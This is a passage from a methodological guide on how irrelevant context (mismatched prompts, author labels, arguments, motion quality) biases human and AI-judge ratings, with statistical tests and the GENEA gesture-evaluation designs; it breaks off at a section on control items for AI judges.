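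Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises researchers to set the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect that matters to them. How the scores will be used can suggest a figure. Suppose a team compares chatbots whose off-topic rates differ by at most 30 percentage points, and ignores differences of less than 1 point in their self-contradiction scores. A 3-point leak would distort the comparison by up to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points, just under the 1-point threshold.

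If raters flag 5% of answers in both arms, the number of targets per arm for an 80% chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.03² ≈ 900.

This is about twice the number needed to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, and it is enough only if there is no leak. If the true leak is a harmless 1 point, the team needs about 1,600. At a base rate of 1%, the formula gives only about 190 for the same 3-point margin, but that margin would let the flag rate quadruple. A half-point margin would be more sensible at that base rate and requires about 6,800.

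A margin chosen after seeing the data can't support a pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data would have satisfied for each null result, but treats it only as a limit on how large the effect could be. One estimate was close to zero (−0.08 standard deviations), but its limit was ±0.43, so the study advises reading that result as inconclusive.

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) used an equivalence test in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* to study the effect of surrounding text. Ten professional translators scored passages translated from English into Korean on a scale from 0 to 100. In some documents one system had translated every passage, and in others the passages came from different systems, so that the level of politeness, for example, changed between sentences. The translators didn't know about the mixing. Kim and colleagues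 compared the scores each translator gave in the two conditions, having set an equivalence margin of 3 points. Scores averaged 1.00 higher in mixed documents, with a 90% interval from −0.04 to 2.05. The whole interval was within the margin, so the scores were equivalent.

Equivalence was a bad result here. The translators had instructions to lower a passage's score if it was inconsistent with the rest of the document, so the scores should have changed. The mixing was noticeable, since in a separate check three other raters picked the unmixed version as the work of one translator in 87% of 102 pairs.

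In the same experiment, one difference was statistically significant but still within the 3-point margin. Passages in mixed documents scored 1.09 points higher than passages shown alone, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.65, which excludes zero but is well inside the margin. A team that used only a significance test would call this difference a leak, and with enough ratings it would find one in almost every comparison.

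### Testing several criteria

When a form has ten context-independent criteria, a team that tests each one for a leak may find one by accident. If there is no leak and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections. *Holm's procedure* limits the chance of any false alarm. The team sorts its m p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the leaks the team reports.

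Suppose the p-values are 0.0009 for self-contradiction, 0.03 for factual accuracy and 0.20 for spelling. Under Holm's procedure, the first is below 0.05/3 = 0.017 but the second is above 0.05/2 = 0.025, so the team reports a leak only for self-contradiction. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the limit for the second is 2 × 0.05/3 = 0.033, so the team also reports a leak for factual accuracy. Holm's stricter rule makes sense if the team would dismiss or retrain raters over a reported leak, and Benjamini-Hochberg makes sense if it would only look more closely.

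By contrast, a team that wants to declare its raters free of leaks on every criterion needs no correction for multiple tests if it requires every equivalence test to succeed, because one unsuccessful test prevents the declaration. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, treats groups of annotators similarly. Researchers can require a pass in every group, but they should account for multiple tests when they draw conclusions about single groups. Requiring every test to succeed makes overall success harder, though. If three independent tests each have an 80% chance of succeeding, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

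### Repeated answers from an AI judge

An AI judge that starts each rating afresh can't remember earlier ones, so the team can show it every target in every arm without a Latin square. The team can also repeat each rating many times at little cost, and may be tempted to count the repeats as extra data.

Consider a judge that gives the same verdict every time, and suppose that its verdicts on the 200 answers match those in the table. McNemar's test has a simple approximate version,

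z = (20 − 4) / √(20 + 4) = 3.3,

where anything above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If the team runs the judge ten times and pools the results, the 4 and 20 become 40 and 200, and z rises to 10.3. The team has learned nothing new about how the judge would treat other answers, but its result looks far more certain.

Repeats are useful when the judge's verdicts vary, because averaging them removes some of the random variation. But they can't remove the variation between targets. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, even unlimited repeats would reduce the variance of the average score by only two-thirds. The correct method is to average the repeats for each target in each arm and then analyse one difference per target. The analysis should also allow for groups of targets that share a source, such as five chatbots' answers to the same prompt. On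 DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

Using several AI judges adds less information than you would expect from their number, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges gave about as much information as two independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges gave about as much as 3.5 independent ones. Ignoring this can change a conclusion. In the same study, ten judges each voted on the same 100 pairs of answers. The result was significant when the analysis treated the 1,000 votes as independent (z = 2.03) but not when it counted each pair once (z = 1.52).

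Judges from one vendor may share training data and methods, and therefore weaknesses. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects AI judges, retracted a claim from its earlier version that rested on three judges from the same vendor. The new version covers 25 models from eight vendors and calculates standard errors with the vendor as the unit.

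## What audits of human annotators have found

Few researchers have included swap items in human raters' work, and the most complete test so far is a 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues. When an answer appeared under the wrong prompt, their annotators reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions, although they were instructed to judge both separately from relevance. Relevance probably does influence these judgments, at least for factual errors, but the size and cause of the effect are uncertain.

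### Ratings of 900 outputs

Hosking and colleagues studied what people reward when they give a chatbot's answer a single overall score, because developers use such scores to train and compare models. They collected 900 outputs from four language models (Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and two sizes of Cohere's Command) and from the human-written texts that came with the datasets. All four models are long out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to current chatbots. The results about the annotators, who were ordinary people working online, depend less on which models wrote the answers.

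The annotators answered yes or no to questions about ten types of error in each output. These were harmful content, language mistakes, overstepping what a chatbot can do (such as offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusal, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, inconsistency with the request and self-contradiction. A different group gave each output only an overall score from 1 to 5. Including quality checks, there were 4,440 annotations.

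Each screen showed one prompt and two outputs. In ordinary pairs, the outputs came from different sources. In "distractor" pairs, both came from the same model, but one was a reply to a different prompt. Since the same model wrote both, Hosking and colleagues expected similar error rates on every question that doesn't depend on the prompt. The annotators clearly noticed the mismatch, because they rated the distractor below the other output more than 97% of the time.

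The table shows which error rates rose for the distractors. The second column gives the share of ordinary outputs with each error, averaged over the five sources.

| Error type | Ordinary outputs with this error | Should a mismatch raise it? | Did it rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | 5.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Inconsistency with the request | 5.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Repetition | 2.8% | No | No |
| Refusal | 1.9% | No | No |
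| Wrong formatting | 2.6% | No | No |
| Factual errors | 6.0% | No | Yes |
| Self-contradiction | 1.6% | No | Yes |

The instructions told annotators, "Where possible, please judge each criteria/error separately from each other," and gave the rule about correct but irrelevant information as an example. The example named factuality and contradiction, the two criteria that annotators did not judge separately, so even an explicit instruction did not prevent the problem. The published instructions cover only seven of the ten error types, the same seven as in a later experiment, so the first annotators may have read a slightly different version.

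The annotators also earned £0.60 for each pair, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read a prompt (sometimes a whole news article) and two answers, look up facts, and fill in the form for both answers.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators who formed a bad first impression of an answer then expected it to contain errors. The pattern in the table fits this explanation fairly well. Annotators agreed least about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94). A first impression can affect a verdict more when the question is hard, and it is much harder to tell whether an answer's facts are right than whether it refuses a request.

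### How much the distractors prove

The paper describes a comparison between a distractor and the output next to it, not between one output under two prompts. Contrast between the neighbours may therefore have exaggerated the leak. The two texts also differ in content. For example, a how-to guide may contain more claims that could be false than a summary of an article. Such differences average out over many random pairs, but not necessarily over a few.

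The paper's text doesn't give the number of distractors, which matters most for self-contradiction because it was rarely flagged. The average rate was 1.6%, or only 14 of the 900 ordinary outputs. If there were 100 distractor pairs, we would expect one or two of the neighbours to be flagged, and eight to ten of the distractors would have to be flagged for an exact test to show a significant difference at the 5% level. Factual errors were nearly four times as common, so the evidence for that leak is probably stronger. Low error rates also weaken the reassuring results for refusal and formatting errors, because a modest rise in either could easily have been missed.

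The paper shows the size of the changes only in a chart. The file of combined ratings in the project's public repository, *human-feedback-paper*, leaves out the distractors, so anyone who wants exact figures has to calculate them from the individual ratings. A new analysis could also improve on the original comparison by directly comparing a distractor's ratings under the two prompts wherever it also appears as an ordinary item.

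The cause would remain unclear even with a precise figure. The form asked whether a response was inconsistent with the request and whether it was "inconsistent with *itself*", so some annotators may have confused the two questions. Others may have checked facts against the prompt, despite being told not to. Clearer questions might prevent these mistakes, but a halo effect could remain.

### Confident answers and missed errors

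Factors other than mismatched prompts can also distort a judgment of fact. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer cautiously, authoritatively, in simple words or in technical language. The experiment included 1,500 outputs and 7,200 annotations, and used text from Llama 2 13B in place of the human-written texts.

This was not a swap, because changing the tone changes the target itself. The table therefore compares the crowd's ratings with expert annotations that Hosking and colleagues made themselves.

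| Tone of the answer | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, experts | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The three tones ranked in opposite orders when sorted by how often the crowd and the experts reported factual errors. The crowd reported errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, while the experts reported them half as often in cautious answers. The crowd's rate was therefore more than half of the experts' rate for cautious answers but less than a tenth of it for authoritative ones.

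The experts' figures of 12.5% and 24.6% come from small samples. They are consistent with 6 of 48 outputs and 14 of 57, and a difference of that size could be due to chance. The tone of the answers may have influenced the experts too. But even if cautious and authoritative answers contained the same number of errors, the crowd still treated the authoritative ones much more leniently. The figures exclude refusals, which made up 3.5% of answers without a special instruction and 24% of cautious ones.

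Tone also affected judgments of repetition. Experts found repetition in 10.5% of authoritative answers and 5.1% of answers without a special instruction, while the crowd found it in 1.2% and 3.2%. Repetition is visible in the text itself, and a mismatched prompt had not changed its ratings, so a criterion can pass a swapped-context test and still be affected by tone.

Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of .68. Hosking and colleagues note that the causal direction is unclear, since good answers might simply sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2 was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Its developers had trained it on human preferences by reinforcement learning, which may have taught it to sound confident, but the models differed in too many other ways to be sure.

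### Overall scores

In a regression of the overall scores on the error flags, refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller weights, and four of the ten error types had none, probably because they were rare. A single score can therefore hide factual errors, which is a good reason to ask about them separately. But separate ratings don't fully solve the problem if raters let other properties of the response influence them.

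The annotators who checked for errors also gave an overall score afterward. For nearly every error type, these scores correlated more strongly with the error flags than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for particular errors primes people to give those errors more weight in their overall judgment.

Priming is plausible, but this comparison can't establish it because the same annotators gave both the error flags and the overall scores. An annotator who dislikes an answer may both flag more errors and give it a lower score, which would raise the correlation without any priming. Campbell and Fiske distrusted correlations between ratings from one rater for the same reason. Comparing each annotator's overall scores with other annotators' error flags would remove this problem.

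The groups' average scores differed by at most 0.13 points on the five-point scale for any source. If priming occurred, it mainly changed which answers got low scores. Hosking and colleagues avoided this risk in their main analysis by collecting overall scores from people who had never seen the list of errors, a sensible precaution for any team that wants both kinds of rating.

### The dispute over reference translations

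Machine translation researchers have disagreed about whether a swap revealed any bias. When Fomicheva and Specia swapped the reference translations, their main evidence was how well the volunteers agreed, rather than the difference between the groups' average scores. If the reference influences people, two volunteers with the same reference should agree more than two with different ones.

Average agreement (kappa) was .197 between volunteers who had the same reference translation and .163 between volunteers who had different ones. The 99% confidence intervals did not overlap, so Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases raters. They recommended comparing machine translations with the original text instead. Five other volunteers who knew Chinese did this, and their average kappa was .190.

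Ma and colleagues examined the published code and found that the intervals were too narrow. The calculation resembled a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data and measuring how much the result varies. Each sample should be as large as the original, and the same item may be drawn more than once. The code drew only 20 pairs of volunteers at a time, never repeated a pair within a sample, and did this 50 times rather than the more usual 1,000. It also left too much of the resulting distribution outside the interval. With these errors corrected, the intervals overlapped.

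In comparisons between two pairs of volunteers, the pairs' kappas differed significantly 13% of the time when only one pair shared a reference and 12% of the time when both did.

These corrections remove the original proof, but they don't show that references have no effect. Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference. Comparing individual pairs also can't reveal an average difference of only .034, because a kappa calculated from 100 translations is too imprecise.

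Ma and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment that used corrected machine translations, called *post-edits*, as references. Professional translators corrected each machine translation while looking at the original text, but they did not see any reference translation or know the purpose of the study. A post-edit differs from the machine translation only where the translator thought something was wrong, so a rater who compares the two has little reason to penalise a correct translation for its choice of words.

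Crowdworkers then rated every machine translation from 0 to 100, against an ordinary reference in one run and against its post-edit in another. Each translation received at least 15 ratings per run. If raters penalised unfamiliar wording, some good translations would score well against the post-edit and badly against the ordinary reference, but almost none did. Scores from the two runs correlated at .885 for the 100 Chinese-to-English translations from the first study and at .854 for 70 English-to-Spanish ones.

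For comparison, the study included BLEU, an automatic score that counts word sequences shared with the reference and so penalises different wording. Its correlations with the post-edit ratings were only .399 and .588. Part of this gap may arise because BLEU is a cruder measure of quality, but the contrast suggests that human raters depended much less on wording.

One Spanish translation scored well against its post-edit and badly against the ordinary reference. The original phrase was "A straightforward man". The machine translation was "Un hombre sencillo", a simple or unpretentious man, and the reference translation was "Un hombre sincero", a sincere man. Ma and colleagues considered both correct. The raters were right that the machine translation didn't express the reference's meaning, but their low score was a poor measure of the translation's quality. More careful raters would not have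 fixed this, because the problem was the question they were asked.

The new experiment would not reveal whether ordinary references lowered every score by the same amount, because Ma and colleagues standardised the scores and compared them by correlation. The different group averages that Fomicheva and Specia reported could include such a shift. Ma and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that references seldom change which translations people consider better, but they don't show that references leave the general level of the scores unchanged. A uniform shift does little harm when a team ranks several systems against the same references, but it could mislead a team that compares scores from test sets with different references.

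Fomicheva and Specia also reported that the gap in agreement varied over the session and was smallest for the middle fifth of the translations. They suggested that people judge most independently once they know the task and before they tire, and recommended training and shorter batches. The advice is reasonable, but each fifth contained only 20 translations, so the pattern may well be due to chance.

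### Later studies

No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the distractor test with human raters. Some projects have adopted similar lists of errors without adding such a check. For *REPA* (2025), Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues asked three annotators to compare pairs of Russian chatbot answers to about 1,000 requests on ten error types. They based these types loosely on several earlier lists, including one by Hosking and colleagues. Their account of the annotation describes no mismatched items. At least two of the three annotators agreed about self-contradiction in every pair, but they would also agree if they all mistook irrelevance for contradiction.

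Recent experiments that keep the target fixed have mostly varied what people are told about its author. The best of them, *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. For 30 of the styles, the researchers had the language model GPT-4 write its own version. They showed 556 people five pairs of passages each, and from each pair people chose the one that better matched the named style. One group saw no author labels, another saw correct labels and a third saw the labels reversed.

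| Labels | Share of choices for GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% |

The passages were identical in all three groups, so the labels caused the 13.7-percentage-point difference between the correct-label and reversed-label groups. The group without labels fell in between, which suggests that a human label helped a passage about as much as an AI label hurt it. However, the human label also named Queneau and his translator, so people may have been deferring to a well-known writer rather than to human authorship in general. Haverals and Martin tried more neutral labels, but only with AI judges. Either influence would bias ratings meant to measure style alone.

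In one of the 30 styles, the lipogram, the passage could not contain the letter "e", a rule that people could check by looking. GPT-4's version contained nine. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose it. When it was falsely labeled as human-written, 6 of 33 did, so the false label gave it no advantage. This fits the idea that context matters less when raters can check a definite rule, but it is only one style, the groups were small, and the drop could be due to chance.

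Labels also affect ratings of empathy. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, people rated replies from physicians and a chatbot under true or false labels. They rated the chatbot's replies as more empathic whichever label they saw, and rated replies from either source as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes similar results from nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, with 6,282 participants in total. The label's effect is a leak if raters are meant to judge how well the words acknowledge someone's distress, but the label is relevant if they are meant to judge whether the writer cares.

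Arguments about an answer can also influence its rating. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of the plausibility of 200 answers to everyday questions. Next to each answer, raters saw a language model's argument for it, against it, or both. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the answer was "bedroom". The argument for it was that a bedroom is a private space, and the argument against it was that many people share theirs.

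On questions about social situations, raters gave answers an average of 3.33 with a supporting argument and 2.28 with an opposing one. On general-knowledge questions, the averages were 3.39 and 2.62. The ratings without any argument came from an earlier study, so comparisons with them are less reliable. Compared with no argument, a supporting argument raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that people begin to doubt an obvious answer when someone argues for it.

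This movement towards the middle also resembles the compression that Lau and colleagues found when people read any passage before judging a sentence. Compression can't explain everything, since it would have raised the low ratings of wrong answers, and opposing arguments lowered them further. But without a condition in which raters read an irrelevant text of similar length, we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from the extra reading. It is also unclear whether plausibility ratings should have stayed fixed. Unlike the name of a passage's author, an argument that many people share a bedroom gives a rater a sensible reason to reconsider.

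## Changing the question when raters cannot separate two properties

When raters' judgment of one property affects their judgment of another, a team can rewrite its instructions, hide the context, give each criterion to different raters, or replace the ratings with a comparison in which the unwanted property is the same on both sides. The choice depends on which judgment affects the other. If an irrelevant prompt makes raters see contradictions in an answer, hiding the prompt removes the cause. But if polished writing makes raters think that an answer fits its prompt, hiding the prompt won't help, because they need to see it to judge the fit.

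### Instructions, hidden context and separate raters

Rewriting the instructions takes the least work. It can correct a misunderstanding but may do little against a halo effect, and the explicit rule in Hosking and colleagues' audit did not prevent a leak. Testing whether the new wording worked takes more effort. Suppose the team that found the 8-point leak with 200 answers hopes to halve it. If the flag still changes between contexts for about 8% of answers under the new wording, the team needs roughly 940 answers per wording, each rated in both contexts, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

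Hiding the context is more reliable, because a prompt can't influence raters who never see it. The team then needs a second form and a second reading, since somebody still has to see the prompt to judge relevance. If the same person rates both properties, they must rate self-contradiction before seeing the prompt.

Hiding the context is impossible when raters need it to judge relevance or to understand a reply such as "It opens at nine." Showing a reduced version of the context can also remove what raters need. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Carolyn Saund and Stacy Marsella in which people watched silent clips of gestures and rated how well they matched a transcript of the speech. The ratings did not differ significantly between real gestures and randomly chosen ones, but they correlated highly with how energetic the speaker looked.

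Giving each criterion to a different rater stops one verdict from influencing the next, but every rater still sees the prompt. It also takes more reading, since a form with five criteria requires five people to read each answer instead of one.

### A control item that came second

The GENEA (Generation and Evaluation of Non-verbal Behaviour for Embodied Agents) challenges show what a team can do when none of these remedies is enough. In each challenge, research teams use the same recordings of human speech and movement to build systems that generate gestures for a talking 3D character. Crowdworkers then judge the resulting videos. The organisers want to know whether each system's motion looks human and whether it suits what the character is saying.

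In 2020 the GENEA Challenge organisers ran one study on the quality of the motion and another on how well it suited the speech. Raters used nearly the same form in both, scoring each video from 0 to 100. In the speech study, the videos had sound and the organisers told raters to ignore the quality of the motion. They also included a control that paired human motion with unrelated speech, and expected it to come last. *The GENEA Challenge 2022* (Yoon, Wolfert and colleagues, 2022) reports that the control received the second-highest rating for suiting the speech, above every synthetic system.

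The control exposed the problem because it separated the quality of the motion from its connection with the speech, two properties that normally go together in human motion. *A large, crowdsourced evaluation of gesture generation systems on common data* (2021), the original report on the challenge, explains that the control used the same motion clips as the natural condition. The organisers therefore assumed that it looked equally human and didn't ask raters to judge how human it looked. Only the connection with the speech was missing, so the control's high score must have come from something else, most likely the quality of the motion. Without the control, the results would have looked reasonable, with human motion at the top and the synthetic systems below it.

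A correlation between the two ratings is less clear evidence that raters cannot separate the properties. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023) reports a correlation of over .5 between the two ratings of each motion segment in the 2020 data, but a good system might produce motion that both looks human and suits the speech. That could not explain high ratings for fit with the speech when the gestures are human but taken from a different sentence.

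This mistake is the reverse of the one with the gin recipe. Changing the context should have lowered the rating much more than it did, but the attractive motion kept it high.

The raters' scores could not show which systems were responding to the speech, but the raters may have been partly right. Many gestures only mark the rhythm of speech, and a natural movement may suit a random sentence better than a jerky one does. Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, accept that people can't fully separate the two properties, because motion has to look good enough before it can seem appropriate.

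### Two clips from one system

For the 2022 challenge, the organisers silenced the videos when they asked whether the motion looked human. They couldn't do this for the question about speech, so they changed that question from a rating to a choice. Each screen showed two videos with the same speech and with motion from the same system. The system had generated one motion for that speech and the other for a different sentence. Raters chose the motion that matched the speech better in rhythm, intonation and meaning, or said the two were equal.

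The organisers built the pairs from 48 speech segments averaging 9.5 seconds. They shuffled the motion so that no segment kept its own, and started every clip at the beginning of a phrase. A system's score is the share of votes for the matched motion, with ties split equally.

A small model shows why this controls for quality. Let qᵢ be how good clip i looks and f the advantage of matching the speech. When a rater compares matched clip i with mismatched clip j, the difference is

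(qᵢ + f) − qⱼ = f + (qᵢ − qⱼ).

The permutation uses every clip once as the matched motion and once as the mismatched one, so the differences in quality add up to zero over all 48 pairs and only f remains. If a system's motion doesn't depend on the speech, f is zero and the votes should split 50–50, however human the motion looks. The differences cancel only approximately, because the organisers had to lengthen or shorten clips to fit the new speech.

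Ten teams took part in two versions of the challenge, one for the full body and one for the upper body. The table shows some of the full-body results.

| Source of motion | Median human-likeness (0 to 100) | Preference for matched motion |
|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 70 | 74.0% |
| System rated most human-like | 71 | 57.1% |
| System with the best match to speech | 36 | 60.5% |
| Baseline that used only the text | 27.5 | 51.6% |

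For the upper body, the human recordings scored 75.4% and the best system 59.7%. One system in each version looked significantly more human than the recordings, which had flaws such as poor finger tracking. Yet every system matched the speech far less well than the recordings did. The 2020 method would probably have hidden this gap by giving higher scores to the systems that looked most human.

The task is hard because the mismatched clips also showed somebody speaking and began at the start of a phrase, so the top score for human motion is only about 75%. A system at 60% is therefore about two-fifths of the way from chance (50%) to human performance.

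*Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* also reports a much weaker correlation between the two judgments than in 2020. This fits the claim that the new question separates them better, but part of the drop may come from random error, since a choice between three options gives less information than a score out of 100.

### Graded preferences

In 2023 the organisers replaced the three options with five, from −2 (the mismatched motion is clearly better) to +2 (the matched motion is clearly better). They used 41 segments and tested 12 new systems and two baselines. *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 0.81 for human motion and 0.39 for the best system. Most of the others scored between about 0.10 and 0.27. With ties split, raters preferred the best system's matched motion 62% of the time, which had hardly changed from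 the best result the year before.

The change seemed to make the test more precise. Of 105 pairs of conditions, 56 differed significantly, compared with 13 of 45 and 10 of 55 in 2022. But each condition also received nearly twice as many votes, and the organisers used a less strict correction for multiple tests, so the improvement can't be attributed to the finer scale alone.

They also tried the design with a different context, the other person in the conversation. Each system generated two motions for a character who was mostly listening. The character's own audio was the same both times, but the partner's speech and movement differed. Raters saw both motions next to the same partner and chose the one that suited the interaction better. The best system averaged only 0.09, and another averaged −0.21, significantly below chance.

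A system that ignores its partner should score zero, so a negative score needs another explanation. Kucherenko and colleagues don't settle on one, but mention that the mismatched motions came from artificial conversations, in which the two sides had never spoken to each other. This means that, unlike in the speech test, the clips never exchanged roles. If the artificial input happened to produce better-looking motion, the design would not cancel that advantage.

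### What the comparison gives up

The method's main drawback is that it gives no absolute score. It measures how much better a motion suits its own speech than other speech, which Yoon and colleagues also call specificity. A system that always produces small, calm hand movements that go reasonably well with any sentence will score 50%, the same as a system whose gestures suit nothing. The score also doesn't distinguish poor timing from gestures with the wrong meaning, because the GENEA question combined the two.

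The method also distinguishes less well between systems. In the 2022 full-body study, the ratings of human-likeness separated 40 of 45 pairs of conditions, while the choices separated 13, nine of which were comparisons with human motion. Yoon and colleagues say the change gives up resolution to reduce bias. That is worthwhile when the alternative is measuring the wrong property precisely, but a team with a small budget may be unable to rank its systems.

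Differences in quality between clips can still affect the result, even though they cancel on average. Suppose raters give a clip an extra half point for matching the speech and always choose the clip with the higher total, and the difference in quality between two clips is normally distributed around zero. They will choose the matched clip 69% of the time if the standard deviation of that difference is 1 point, but only 60% of the time if it is 2 points. A system with uneven quality therefore gets a lower score than one with consistent quality that follows the speech equally well.

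The way a team counts ties can also change which of two systems scores higher. In the upper-body study, the system that looked least human received 282 votes for the matched motion, 159 for the mismatched motion and 548 ties. With ties split equally, it scored 56.2%, behind the leader's 59.7%. Without ties, it scores 64% and the leader 62%. Raters called a tie more than half the time for this system, but when they did choose, they picked the matched motion slightly more often than they did for the leader. A team should decide how to count ties before it sees the votes.

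### The 2025 and 2026 benchmark

Few researchers outside the challenges adopted the method. Nagy and colleagues reviewed 26 gesture-generation papers from leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 and found that none used mismatched clips or controlled for motion quality in any other way. Most showed raters videos from different systems and changed only the question, as the first GENEA challenge had done. Some papers reported that their generated gestures matched the speech about as well as human gestures did, or better.

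To test such claims, Nagy and colleagues asked the developers of six recent models to train them on the same dataset, and collected 16,000 votes. They also changed the pairs so that both videos show the same motion, one with its own speech and the other with different speech. Raters answer "In which video do the character's movements fit the speech better?" Motion quality is therefore equal within every pair, not just on average. One voice or sentence may be more appealing than the other, but a team can balance this by using each speech clip equally often as the matched and the mismatched speech.

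The conference version, *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (2026), adds a model called Seamless and brings the total to 20,000 votes. The table compares human motion with four of the seven models. The realism score is an Elo rating, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of comparisons. The score for matching the speech runs from 0 to 1, with chance at 0.5.

| Source of motion | Realism, without sound | Match to speech |
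|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 1118 | 0.739 |
| Seamless | 1112 | 0.751 |
| ConvoFusion | 1084 | 0.495 |
| RAG-Gesture | 1066 | 0.491 |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 684 | 0.609 |

ConvoFusion looks nearly as real as the human recordings, which raters would prefer in only about 55% of comparisons, but raters could not tell its matched speech from the mismatched speech. DiffuseStyleGesture looks by far the least real, but it matches the speech better than any other model except Seamless. If the question about speech were still measuring mainly realism, ConvoFusion would score higher on it than DiffuseStyleGesture. RAG-Gesture scores at chance here, although it comes from one of the papers that had reported a match to speech close to or better than that of human motion.

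Seamless is the first model in these studies to equal human motion on both questions. Its lead of 0.012 over the recordings is well within the margin of error. The recordings contain tracking errors and some of the speakers gesture little, so equalling them doesn't make a model's gestures perfect. These scores give a clear preference twice the weight of a slight one, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentages from 2022.

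Practice is still mixed. *RoboGesture* (August 2026) had 100 people compare videos from different systems on rhythm, meaning and physical accuracy. Raters using this design can still favor smooth motion when asked about meaning. *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (October 2026) reports the timing, direction and naturalness of pointing gestures separately. It found that one system pointed more accurately than the recorded humans but didn't look more natural. Pointing accuracy can be measured geometrically, without relying on a rater's impression.

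### The same design for text

Suppose the hardware chain is choosing between two assistants. Assistant A writes smooth, friendly prose, and assistant B is blunt. Raters score from 1 to 5 how well each answer fits the customer's situation, and A gets 4.4 while B gets 3.6. The team suspects that raters are rewarding the prose. It can't hide the customer's question from them, because it wants to measure fit, so it builds a comparison within each assistant.

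1. Collect 200 questions that ask for the same kind of help in different circumstances. One customer wants a drill for hanging pictures on plasterboard, another drills into brick all day, and a third has weak wrists.
2. Have each assistant answer all 200.
3. Pair each question with another customer's answer by the same shuffle and shift as for swap items. Use the same order for both assistants, so that they face equally difficult mismatches, and reshuffle if two paired customers need the same advice.
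4. Show a rater one question with two answers from the same assistant, one written for this customer and one for another, in random order.
5. Ask which answer fits the customer's situation better, and allow "equal".

The questions have to be similar. If the other answer were about paint for a nursery, raters would choose correctly almost every time, and both assistants would score close to 100%. These invented results are based on one vote per question for each assistant.

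| | Own answer chosen | Equal | Other answer chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60 | 96 | 44 | (60 + 48) / 200 = 54% |
| Assistant B | 136 | 40 | 24 | (136 + 20) / 200 = 78% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about 49% to 59% for A and 73% to 83% for B. A's answers are nearly interchangeable, so its higher rating probably came from its style or from advice that suits everyone. B adapts its advice to the customer. B's bluntness can't have lowered its score much, because both answers in each pair were blunt.

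The result doesn't prove that B gives better advice. B might recommend an unsuitable drill to each customer but mention their plasterboard or weak wrists, and raters would still match the answers to the right people. An assistant could even score well just by repeating the customer's details. The team should therefore have someone who knows about drills check a sample of the answers for accuracy or, before raters see the answers, remove sentences that only restate the question.

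The team can also borrow the newer gesture design, showing raters one answer with two customers' questions and asking which customer it suits better. The prose is then identical on both sides, and raters have only one answer to read.

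## Control items for AI judges

An AI judge that keeps no memory between ratings can rate every target in every arm, so thousands of swaps cost little to run. But the judge's own knowledge can distort its ratings, much as a mismatched prompt can. A language model comparing a chemistry answer with a reference usually has an answer of its own, while a crowdworker often has to rely on the reference alone.

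Researchers have tested whether AI judges use context that should decide the verdict and ignore context that should not affect it. Judges have failed both kinds of test.

All these tests need identical instructions in every arm, because AI judges are sensitive to wording. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 versions of the instructions for a judge of harmful content. The judge called 13.3% to 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the version. Across six models, rewording alone moved the rate by 10.8 percentage points on average, more than the 8-point leak in the invented example.

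### A reference that should decide the verdict

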